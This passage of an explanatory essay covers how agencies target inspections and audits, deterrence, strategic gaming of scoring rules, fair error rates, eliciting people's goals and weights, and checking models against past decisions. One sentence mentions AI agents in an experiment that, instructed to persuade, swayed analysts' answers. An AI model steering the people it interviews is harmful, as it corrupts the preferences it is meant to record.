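A short-sighted inspector follows the threshold rule, so she inspects when she thinks the chance of a risky spell is above 600 / 2,000, or 30 per cent. After enough clean inspections, her estimate falls to 30 per cent. If it fell further, she would stop inspecting and it would drift back up, so she inspects part of the time and her estimate stays at 30 per cent until she finds another violation. A week without inspections then costs an average of 0.30 × $2,000 = $600, the same as a week with them, so her average cost is $600 a week however often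 she inspects. Her data would save money only if they showed that the risk was well below 30 per cent, and she never keeps inspecting long enough to find out. Che and colleagues prove that in their model short-sighted use of data is never better in the long run than ignoring it.

A far-sighted inspector keeps inspecting when her estimate is below 30 per cent because she values the information. If she holds her estimate at 20 per cent, a week without inspections costs only $400, so her average cost falls below $600. The lower she holds the estimate, the more she has to inspect to keep it there, and at some point the extra information isn't worth the expense. Inspecting to learn more also gains her nothing if violations are so rare that she should never inspect, or so common that she should never stop.

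The result that short-sighted use of data performs the same as no use assumes that inspections are the only source of information. If tenants can complain or victims can sue, the inspector can infer from a lack of complaints and lawsuits that an area is probably safe, and short-sighted use of data may then save money. New York's inspectors received complaints, so the result is no reason to dismiss the city's gains. It applies better to violations that nobody else notices, such as a landlord's unreported rent.

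### Curiosity and commitment

Che and colleagues next let landlords decide whether to break the rules. A landlord converts a home if the chance of detection is lower than his gain divided by the penalty. If he gains $2,000 and the penalty is $10,000, any chance of detection above 20 per cent deters him. A city that could commit to inspecting slightly more often than this would deter everyone. But inspections would then find nothing, and an inspector who thinks only about this week's costs would stop. Landlords know this, so they break the rules just often enough to make inspections worth their cost.

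Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty doubles to $20,000, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter landlords. An inspector who ignores her data therefore inspects half as often, and the violation rate stays the same.

Exploration helps because a far-sighted inspector visits more often than the current risk justifies, and landlords who expect these extra visits break the rules less. Her interest in learning partly substitutes for a promise she could not otherwise keep. When she explores, higher penalties also reduce violations.

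This benefit disappears if landlords can see the same inspection history as she does. They can then work out her estimate of the risk, and they offend less when it is high and more when it is low. As a result, the value of an inspection always equals its cost, so she gains nothing by learning, and exploring does no better than ignoring the data. This is awkward for a public agency, such as a city that posts every restaurant's results online, because owners then have much of what they need to guess who will be inspected next.

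Agencies that cannot keep their rules secret can instead select cases at random. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) assume that an auditor can commit to a rule and that the people she audits may know it. In one of their examples, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital sets a probability of auditing each case and then draws the cases at random, so employees can know the odds without knowing which cases will be audited. The hospital also chooses the punishment. Harsher punishment deters more, but it also creates a fearful workplace, which is less productive.

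Committing to random checks is probably better for restaurant inspections, since results are often public. It works only if the department keeps making random visits even when they find few violations. A law that sets a minimum inspection rate would help, while an annual target for violations found would make every visit to a clean kitchen look like a waste.

Exploration can still guide the rest of the inspections. For an agency with many targets, Che and colleagues suggest a priority index that combines each target's current risk with the value of learning more about it. A restaurant's index tends to fall after clean inspections and may rise again while it goes uninspected. The method is an approximation, but it keeps the department from permanently ignoring restaurants that once looked safe.

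### What tax audits bring in later

Tax agencies have unusually good evidence on specific deterrence because they choose some people to audit at random. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) examines in-person IRS audits of tax returns filed from 2010 to 2014. Each dollar spent on these audits initially raised $2.17 on average. For the poorer half of taxpayers it raised only $0.96, so by that measure auditing them lost money.

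The researchers then compared people whom the IRS had audited at random with similar people it had not audited. The audited group paid more tax in later years, and the difference lasted for all 14 years in the data. The extra tax was worth 3.2 times the revenue from the initial audit. Extra audits also cost less than the average audit, because some overheads are fixed. Counting both effects, another dollar spent on audits brings in about $5 from the poorer half of taxpayers and more than $12 from those above the 90th percentile of income. The published version of the paper by Boning and colleagues (2025) reports the same returns per dollar.

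Deterrence turned audits of poorer taxpayers from a loss into a large gain, but didn't change which audits raised the most. Later revenue was a similar multiple of initial revenue at all income levels, although the estimates for the top 1 per cent are imprecise. In the example of the two groups, by contrast, one group responded nine times as strongly as the other, enough to reverse the ranking. The audits are therefore some evidence that ranking cases by what inspectors will find can work well, even when deterrence is large.

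But the estimates cover only the people the IRS audited. They don't show whether other taxpayers become more careful when they hear about an audit, or whether people became less careful as the audit rate fell by 40 per cent over the period. General deterrence could differ by income even if specific deterrence doesn't.

Random audits also take time that auditors could spend on people who owe more. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether the IRS could mix targeting with sampling. They treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Each method had to recover unpaid tax and estimate the average amount people underreported.

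| Method | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Pick at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

*Adaptive bin sampling* sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the higher bins, and picks at random within each. Every return has a known chance of selection, so analysts can weight the results to represent all taxpayers, as they could with the families at the hotline. The method recovered about 5 per cent less tax than pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance, and removed nearly all the bias. But its estimates varied a lot from one run to the next. A setting that reduced this spread to 24.5 per cent recovered another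 $1 million less.

Pure targeting recovered the most tax. This need not contradict Che and colleagues, because pure targeting had three advantages that their inspector lacks when she stops looking. Every method began with two years of random audits, and a model can use one audited return to make predictions about similar unaudited ones. Returns also varied so much that even pure targeting reached many different kinds of taxpayer.

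The simulation used historical taxpayer records, so it could not show how taxpayers would react to a new audit policy. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the effect of audits on evasion. Sampling of this kind can measure how much tax people underreport under the present policy, but an agency would have to change the policy to find out how much the policy deters evasion.

### When people learn the rule

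People who know what a model measures may improve their conduct or only their score. A lender's model might use applicants' reported assets, which predict repayment when reported honestly but are easy to invent. If the lender can change only the model, it has to give assets less weight or ignore them, which hurts honest applicants with savings. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the option of checking some claims.

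In their example, an applicant whose score is too low can earn a credential, which takes 0.6 units of effort, or invent assets, which takes 0.2. Getting caught adds a penalty equivalent to 2 units. If the lender checks 5 per cent of claims, the effort and expected penalty for lying total 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so he lies. If it checks 40 per cent, they total 1.0, so he earns the credential. Checking 20 per cent would be just enough, because the total for lying would then be 0.6, the same as for the credential.

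Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that total welfare is highest when a lender checks just enough to deter lies, even if it can afford to check more, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. If some applicants have less to lose from getting caught than others, the best policy allows some lying, so the lies that remain don't prove that the policy has failed.

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so checking 10 per cent of claims with a penalty of 4 units deters as much as checking 20 per cent with a penalty of 2. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts this harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks.

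Tax agencies face a related problem when they use how firms describe themselves to decide whom to audit. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) considers an agency that audits some classes of firm less than others. Suppose it audits ordinary firms that report profits below $100,000, but research firms only if they report less than $60,000. An ordinary firm that earned $150,000 can then call itself a research firm and report $60,000. To prevent this, the agency has to be ready to verify any report below $100,000, by auditing either the profits or the claim to do research.

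Checking the claim costs less than auditing the profits, but it still uses some of the budget. Hämäläinen and colleagues find that an agency that accepts firms' descriptions without checking them can do worse than one that ignores them. They also warn against allocating audits by financial return alone, as a reader of Boning and colleagues' figures might do. If the agency stops auditing one class because the returns are low, firms from other classes will have a reason to join that class. Similarly, if a city rarely inspected cafés, restaurants would soon register as cafés.

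Some people change what they do, not just what they report. An economist who studied Indonesia's cash transfers reports on the development-policy blog Devpolicy that formal employment fell by around 8 per cent in the first year after the later rounds. Recipients were less likely to take new formal jobs, though they did not leave existing ones in significant numbers. The government had ranked households partly by employment, so recipients may have feared that they would lose future help if they had a visible job. Keeping a model secret could weaken such reactions, because people can't tell what affects their score, or strengthen them, because people avoid anything that might. There is little evidence either way about machine-learned rules.

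### Fair error rates when people respond

Assigning penalties by risk can weaken deterrence even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose a department uses a swab test to decide which kitchens to close. 70 per cent of dirty kitchens fail the test, as do 10 per cent of clean ones. In the north 80 per cent of kitchens are dirty, and in the south 10 per cent are. The department closes any kitchen that is more likely than not to be dirty.

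It will close every northern kitchen that it tests, because even a kitchen that passes has a 57 per cent chance of being dirty. It will close none in the south, because a kitchen that fails there has only a 44 per cent chance of being dirty. Owners in both districts therefore have no reason to clean.

The threat of punishment deters an owner to the extent that breaking the rules raises her chance of being punished. That increase is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, prove that the decision rule with the lowest crime rate makes this difference as large as possible in every group. If the test works equally well in both districts, the best decision rule is to close every kitchen that fails. Both districts then have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and the difference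 between the two rates is 60 percentage points. At the original violation rates, however, 97 per cent of the kitchens closed in the north are dirty, compared with 44 per cent in the south, so the false discovery rates differ greatly.

This bears on the dispute over fairness limits. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that a single risk threshold was best for public safety, but they took crime rates as fixed. Jung and colleagues allowed for people responding to penalties. An owner can't control her district's average, so a rule that counts it against her weakens her reason to clean. This is an argument for equal true and false positive rates that doesn't rely on fairness, but it holds only if people respond to penalties.

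The result also depends on the quality of the evidence. If the test is less reliable in one district than in another, the rule that deters best can produce different error rates across districts, and forcing those rates to be equal can increase violations.

The result covers penalties, and it allows inspection rates to differ between groups. Jung and colleagues also consider inspectors who set those rates to find as many violations as possible. These inspectors keep moving to the group with the higher violation rate until the two groups' violation rates are equal. If the groups respond to inspections in the same way, apart from how much deterrence each needs, this behaviour happens to minimise violations when each extra inspection deters less than the last, but maximises them when each deters more.

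For example, suppose two groups of 100 firms each have a violation rate of 0.40 − 0.40q², where q is the share of firms inspected. Splitting 50 inspections equally leads to 75 violations, while putting all 50 in one group leads to 70. But inspectors trying to find the most violations will move to the uninspected group, because its violation rate is 0.40 rather than 0.30.

### Measuring deterrence and acting on it

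A department can estimate general deterrence by choosing some neighbourhoods at random for more frequent inspections, telling the owners there, and later making surprise visits to a random sample of restaurants in all the neighbourhoods. It should assign whole neighbourhoods rather than individual restaurants, because owners talk to each other. The trial also has to last long enough for owners to notice the new inspection rate and believe it will continue.

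Large effects are much easier to measure than small ones. Suppose a trial compares no inspections with inspections of half the firms. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 20 to 2 per cent in group L at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the department would need about 45 surprise visits under each policy. To detect the fall from 30 to 28 per cent in group H, it would need about 8,000 under each. Real trials would need more because neighbouring firms behave alike. The department will probably never measure the response in group H, but a large fall in group L and no clear change in group H would be enough to justify moving inspectors.

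If a trial is impossible, the department can calculate how strong deterrence would have to be to justify changing its plan. When all 50 inspections are in group H, the last one removes 0.30 violations. The first inspection in group L would remove 0.20 + s, so moving one there removes more violations if s is above 0.10. This means that raising the inspection rate in group L by 10 percentage points would have to cut its violation rate by more than 1 point. Experienced inspectors may be able to judge whether an effect that large is likely, even if they can't estimate s.

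Deterrence is hardest to handle for those who want to choose a better outcome to predict, because it depends on the whole inspection policy and their models score one case at a time. They can estimate deterrence for each group of firms and add that estimate to the score of every firm in the group. They should also reserve some inspections for a random sample, or they will stop collecting data on the firms the model rates as safe.

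Finding violations and deterring them are both ways to reduce the number of violations that remain. The score should therefore include that number or, better still, the number of illnesses that result. Either measure already reflects the effect of deterrence, so decision analysts do not need to list deterrence as a separate goal with its own weight.

A minimum inspection rate for every group is consistent with the case for limits, and it ensures that a model still assigns some inspections to the firms that look safest. The minimum has to be high enough for owners to take seriously, because a 1 per cent chance of a visit may satisfy the limit without deterring anyone.

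Residents and owners who help set the goals will learn how the rule works. That does little harm as long as they agree on inspection rates and a lottery picks the restaurants to inspect. If the ranked list were published, owners near the bottom would know that they were unlikely to be inspected and could be less careful.

Departments that rely on inspectors' judgement have a further reason not to judge them by the number of violations they find, because doing so would send every inspector to group H. Critics who oppose building a model can point out that choosing firms by lottery left 30 violations, while a perfectly accurate risk ranking left 34. The lottery does better only because of deterrence, so a trial comparing it with a model has to last long enough for firms to respond.

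## Whether people can say what they want

Every approach except refusing to build a model relies on people to state their goals, and most also need them to say how much of one goal they would give up for another. A model will leave out deterrence, an owner's time or the equal treatment of districts if nobody remembers that it matters. Elicitation is a structured procedure for finding out people's goals and trade-offs. It usually starts with a list of goals and then gives each one a weight. People are bad at listing their goals without help, and the weights they give depend partly on how they are asked.

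### Listing the goals

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether business students could list their own goals for a decision that mattered to them. Each student wrote down every goal they thought relevant. They then read a master list of about 30 possible goals, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. The table gives the averages.

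| Decision | Students | Relevant goals | Listed without help | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive business programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, the students missed slightly more than half of their relevant goals. Those choosing an internship were facing the decision at the time and had a week to think about it. The goals the students missed were also important. In the second study, 35 per cent of students did not list the goal they later ranked first. The internship students rated the goals they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

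Ticking a box is easier than thinking of a goal, so a long list may tempt people to tick goals they hardly care about. To check this, the researchers asked the internship students to rate two extra goals. Mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned, scored 2.9. The other goal was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it, and it scored 4.7. The students were evidently not rating everything highly.

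Executives did no better. In the 1990s Keeney helped Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, work out its goals. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists to correct. Together they produced 39 goals, but the average executive had mentioned only 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half. The group agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, though each executive may not have endorsed every item.

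Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting goals leads to worse decisions. It probably did in the case of Boston's school timetable, because the district left out the disruption to families.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested ways to help people list their goals. In it, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 goals for an internship, then tried again with one of six prompts chosen at random.

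| Prompt | Average number of goals added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any goals you missed | 0.55 |
| Research shows that people list less than half of their goals, so add any more you can | 2.77 |
| The same warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |

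Students added almost no goals when politely asked to check their lists, but many more when warned that the lists were incomplete. On average, they rated the added goals as highly as the original ones. The counts probably overstate the benefit, because some additions reword earlier goals. In a smaller study of 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, a second attempt produced an average of 4.5 extra entries, but these covered only 2.9 more goals on the master list.

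Seeing sample goals seems to make people miss more of the goals that matter to them. Students who saw four examples before they started missed 10.8 relevant goals, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Bond and colleagues suggest that people fixate on the examples and stop looking for other goals. A health department should therefore ask each manager to write a list alone, warn her that it is probably half complete, and challenge her to double it. She should see prompts such as "diners, cooks and owners" or her colleagues' lists only after that.

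### Four ways to get weights

Once the goals are written down, somebody has to weight them. The three inspection policies in the earlier example averted between 60 and 100 illnesses, cost between $250,000 and $500,000, and left a gap of 2 to 12 points between districts.

In *swing weighting*, the manager imagines a policy with the worst result on every goal: 60 illnesses averted, a cost of $500,000 and a gap of 12 points. She picks the goal she would most like to move from worst to best, and that improvement scores 100. Suppose she picks illness, then scores closing the gap from 12 points to 2 at 60 and saving the $250,000 at 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) suggests using cards for this, and prefers the method because it needs few comparisons and non-experts can follow it.

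But nobody would design a policy that does as badly as possible on everything, so the manager has to judge a situation she will never face. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, encountered this problem and used a more general version of the method. It also let the expert give a range of answers, which produces a set of possible weights instead of a single one.

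In *pairwise comparison*, people say how many times more important one goal is than another. The best-known version is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. If the manager says that illness is twice as important as the gap, and the gap twice as important as cost, then illness should be four times as important as cost. If she says six times, her answers conflict. Saaty's method then finds the weights that best fit her answers, here 61 per cent for illness, 27 for the gap and 12 for cost. It also calculates a consistency ratio, which compares the conflict in her answers with that in random ones. Zero means no conflict, and the usual limit is 0.1.

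Her ratio is only about 0.02. With her other two answers unchanged, her third could be anything from about 1.5 to 9, the top of Saaty's scale, and she would still pass, so the check catches only large slips. It also can't detect whether she had the right ranges in mind, because her answers could be perfectly consistent and all refer to the wrong ones. The method is also slow with many goals, because eight goals make 28 pairs to compare.

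Keeney and Raiffa recommended *indifference trade-offs*, which vary two goals and hold the rest fixed. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the procedure as adjusting two hypothetical options until they are equally attractive. One policy might avert 60 illnesses and leave a gap of 2 points, while another leaves a gap of 12. The analyst asks how many illnesses the second would have to avert to be just as good. If the manager says 84, then 24 illnesses make up for 10 points, or 2.4 illnesses per point, as her swing weights imply. If she says 76, the two methods give different results, and the analyst can ask her why.

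In *adaptive choice*, a computer shows the manager two outcomes, she picks one, and her answer determines the next pair. She doesn't have to give a number. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani et al., 2018) uses this method to find out how somebody wants to score a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "inspect" and "leave alone". A classifier's confusion matrix counts its correct and mistaken decisions of each kind. A performance metric turns those counts into a score, for instance by giving each kind of decision a weight.

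Suppose the department wants to know how many needless visits its manager would accept to find one more violation, and the answer lies between 0 and 16. She first compares two lists, one of which finds 10 more violations but wastes 80 more visits. If she prefers the list with more violations, her figure is above 8, and the next pair of lists tests 12. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is half a visit wide.

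Hiranandani and colleagues prove that procedures of this kind need few questions to recover a weighted sum or a ratio of weighted sums, such as the share of visits that find a violation. Their procedures also tolerate some wrong answers. This makes sense because the manager is most likely to answer wrongly when two lists seem about equally good to her, and a mistake there still leaves the search close to her true figure.

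The longer *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), which uses a doctor as its example respondent, points out that companies already compare classifiers in pairs. But the proofs assume that the person's preferences depend only on the confusion matrix. If the manager also cares about which district the wasted visits are in, the search may still produce a precise number, but it will be misleading.

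### Errors in the weights

One predictable error is that people adjust their weights too little when the range of results changes, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber showed in 1993. In the earlier example, policy Q widened the range of the gap, so the gap's weight should have risen from 30 per cent to about 63. If the manager moves each weight only half as far as she should, the gap's weight rises to only about 47 per cent. Closing the gap by one point is then worth 1.2 illnesses instead of 2.4, so the new weights reflect only half her original concern for equal treatment.

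People also give a goal more weight when it is split into parts, as Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988. One likely reason is that people lean towards weighting every item on a list equally. Suppose a manager's true weights are 50 for illness, 20 for cost and 30 for the gap, and her answers fall halfway between these and equal weights. She will give illness 42 per cent. If the form instead lists illness separately for children, adults, older people and visitors, the four parts will add up to 58 per cent. Policy Y wins with the first form, and policy X wins narrowly with the second. Her values are the same in both cases, so whoever designs the form can change the result without anyone noticing.

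The starting position of a slider can have a similar effect. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017), online workers used sliders that began at 5 to say how much they cared about each part of a government budget. They often moved sliders up but rarely down, so their stated weights were far more equal than those implied by their behaviour elsewhere in the experiment. Some may have thought that high numbers on everything would make their opinions count for more. Giving people 100 points to share out would remove that temptation.

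Whether an analyst asks for a decision or a value can affect how cautious a person appears. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the two formats for lotteries. When one option was a sure sum and the other a simple gamble, people tended to look more cautious in their choices than in their valuations. With another kind of gamble the reverse tended to hold, and when neither option was certain there was little difference on average. Results also varied within each type of problem. An analyst therefore can't correct for the format with a standard adjustment. It is safer to use two methods and ask the manager about any large disagreement between the results.

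### Written instructions and past choices

If people struggle to state their preferences, a model could learn from what they do. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices imply they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two in an experiment with 267 Americans.

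Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. An agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had good reason to take care. They then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one agent the person's earlier choices and another the written instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly.

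| Basis for predicting the new choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| AI agent with no information about the person | 65% |
| AI agent with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| AI agent with instructions that an AI wrote from the earlier choices | 73% |
| AI agent with the earlier choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the earlier choices | 75% |

An agent with no information about the person got 65 per cent right. Written instructions raised this by 6 points, to 71 per cent, and past choices raised it by 9, to 74 per cent. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they were not easy ones.

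The participants' writing seems to have been the main problem. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's instructions averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the choices themselves. Past choices had the largest advantage for people who often broke the rules of standard decision theory, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

Written instructions still worked better for 28 per cent of participants, and people were poor at telling which method worked better for them. When one agent predicted better than the other, only 56 per cent of participants chose the better one to act for them, which is not clearly different from guessing. An organisation that wants to delegate decisions should therefore test both methods on choices it has held back.

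These results are only a rough guide to what managers can do. The participants were gambling for themselves with known odds, whereas a manager decides for other people and must compare illness with cost and equal treatment. The participants also wrote their instructions alone, in a session that averaged 27 minutes, while a manager can spend weeks revising hers with an analyst. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours learning from examples. A written rule may do better with unfamiliar cases, such as the city's first delivery-only kitchens. Councillors can also read a written rule and object to it.

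The scoring also treats whatever people chose as correct, so an agent that copies a mistake gets credit for it. This matters more for a department that has neglected one district for years than for a small bet. The problem gets worse when somebody infers goals from an organisation's records, which mix the choices of many people.

### Asking the same question twice

All these methods assume that people would give much the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

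In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on three easy comparisons and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three that divided the group. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time will contradict herself in 24 per cent of pairs of answers to the same comparison (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This is somewhat reassuring for a department, because a manager torn between two policies presumably loses little, by her own standards, whichever she picks.

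The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 to 83 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule without error agreed on 89 per cent, because 60 answers are not enough to identify a rule exactly. More than half of the disagreement might therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

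Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The most consistent participants relied on a few facts about the patients, and tended to rely on fewer as the sessions went on. The least consistent considered many facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

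These changes are hard to interpret. A participant who ends up considering only the years of life a patient would gain may have thought the matter through, or she may be tired of answering. Her later answers are the ones to use if she has thought it through, and her earlier ones if she is tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that her choices alone can't show which is true, so somebody has to ask for her reasons. Their participants were also members of the public judging invented cases, and doctors who make such decisions may be more consistent.

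In other studies, how often people repeat a choice varies widely with the question. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who were nearly indifferent between two lotteries repeated their earlier choice 70.8 per cent of the time, and reversal rates of up to a third are common, according to the paper. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where participants could choose either of two care packages or neither, 57.9 per cent of choices were the same the second time.

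Exact numbers are even less stable. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice when asked whether they would have a test, but only 14 of 42 gave the same sum twice when asked what they would pay. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because nearly everybody wanted the test and matching a sum exactly is difficult. Even so, a department will probably get more consistent answers if it asks for a range.

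### Language models as interviewers

A good interviewer follows up vague answers, but an hour with an analyst for every manager, cook and diner is expensive. Researchers are testing whether language models can do the job more cheaply. *LLMREI* (2025) used chatbots to interview people about what a piece of software should do, and compared their mistakes with those of human interviewers. About half of the chatbots' questions depended strongly on earlier answers. A chatbot with long instructions generally made fewer interviewing mistakes, such as asking very long questions, but one with short instructions uncovered more of the requirements. The number of mistakes in an interview is therefore a poor guide to how complete the resulting list of requirements will be.

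*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system that uses two agents to learn which images a person finds attractive. One agent asks questions, while the other studies the answers, suggests what might explain them and proposes points to pursue. According to the title, the system does better than humans. But a manager has to say what she would sacrifice for each goal, a choice people don't have to make when they say which pictures they like.

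Interviews can easily miss this. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a simple comparison system that asks users how they want information presented. Its instructions suggest asking users to rate things from 1 to 5, such as how important real-world examples are. A user could answer 5 to every such question. An interviewer for the health department would have to ask how many illnesses the manager would accept to close the gap by a point.

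An AI interviewer might also influence people's answers, as the agents in the Anthropic experiment influenced the analysts. Those agents had instructions to persuade, but an interviewer that offers helpful suggestions could have a similar, milder effect. This is one reason for the interviewer to collect a person's own goals before suggesting any. Another is that sample goals made students' lists worse.

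It may be more useful to let the AI write the first draft of the instructions. In Ellis and Huang's main experiment, instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from people's choices worked better than the ones people wrote themselves. A manager could make a dozen choices, read the AI's description of her preferences and correct it. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its drafts did no better than people's own instructions.

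### Whether preferences are found or made

This inconsistency has two possible explanations. One is that people have preferences and each question measures them with some error. An analyst can then ask several times and average the answers, because the errors will tend to cancel out. The other, associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, is that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A different question may then produce a different preference, and the average depends on which questions the analyst asked.

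Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review the evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. People may choose one option over another and then assign a higher value to the one they rejected. They respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent death rate. Some have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's survey answers bore little relation to their earlier ones.

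Developers train language models using people's ratings of the models' responses. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that the verdict depends heavily on who is included, but not that the remaining raters were right. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who considered more facts tended to be less consistent, so removing inconsistent raters could exclude some of the people who think hardest about a question.

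Consistency can also hide a misunderstanding. One manager may always take "fair" to mean equal inspection rates, while another always takes it to mean equal error rates. Both will pass any test that repeats the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that such cases need other methods, such as asking people how they understood the question. A department should do this before it combines several people's answers, or it may average the answers to two different questions.

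*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when asked for their reasons. People who think preferences are constructed would say that these participants were forming a preference as they spoke. Opponents of that view could reply that the question helped the participants notice what they already believed. A record of their choices is consistent with both explanations.

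People probably have broad priorities before anyone asks, such as caring more about lives than about modest savings, but their exact trade-offs seem much more likely to form during the interview. In easy cases, people picked the same patient 99 per cent of the time over two weeks, which would be unlikely if they made up every answer on the spot. But few people have ever considered how many cases of food poisoning they would accept to bring two districts a point closer together, so they may not already have a figure to give.

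A department can often choose a policy without exact weights. In the earlier comparison, policy Y was best over a range of weights, so a manager whose answers stay within that range can choose Y, whether she already held those weights or came up with them when asked. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) recommends following quick interviews with sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the best option changes when the weights do. But if her answers for the weight on illness vary from 50 to 65 per cent, either X or Y could be best, and averaging them would hide that she hasn't decided. She would do better to compare the two policies directly, choose one, and write down why.

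## How to check a specification against what its owners want

A manager who has chosen a target, weights and limits still needs to know whether they match what she wants. She has no complete statement of her goals to compare them with, or she would have used it. But her organisation has usually made thousands of similar decisions, and she can compare the model's choices with those. As at the child-abuse hotline, a difference may come from a goal the model lacks, information the records omit, or a mistake.

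### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues of New York City bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from information the judges also had, using cases from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that following the model could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

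The headline estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. This is doubtful, because a judge may have jailed someone for seeming drunk or hostile in court. The researchers therefore added a comparison that avoids this assumption. It works because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

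Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the model pick the 10 riskiest for jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the model chose better than she did. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, since there is no record of what the 10 people he jailed would have done if released. When the researchers ran this test, the model did better than the stricter judges.

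But the judges may have had another goal. *Omitted payoff bias* is the error of concluding that a model decides better than people when it does better only on the outcome the researcher measured. Suppose Adams has a 40 per cent chance of missing court and a 1 per cent chance of committing a violent crime, while Baker's chances are 20 and 10 per cent. A judge who worries about violence will jail Baker and release Adams, and a researcher who counts only missed appearances will call that a mistake.

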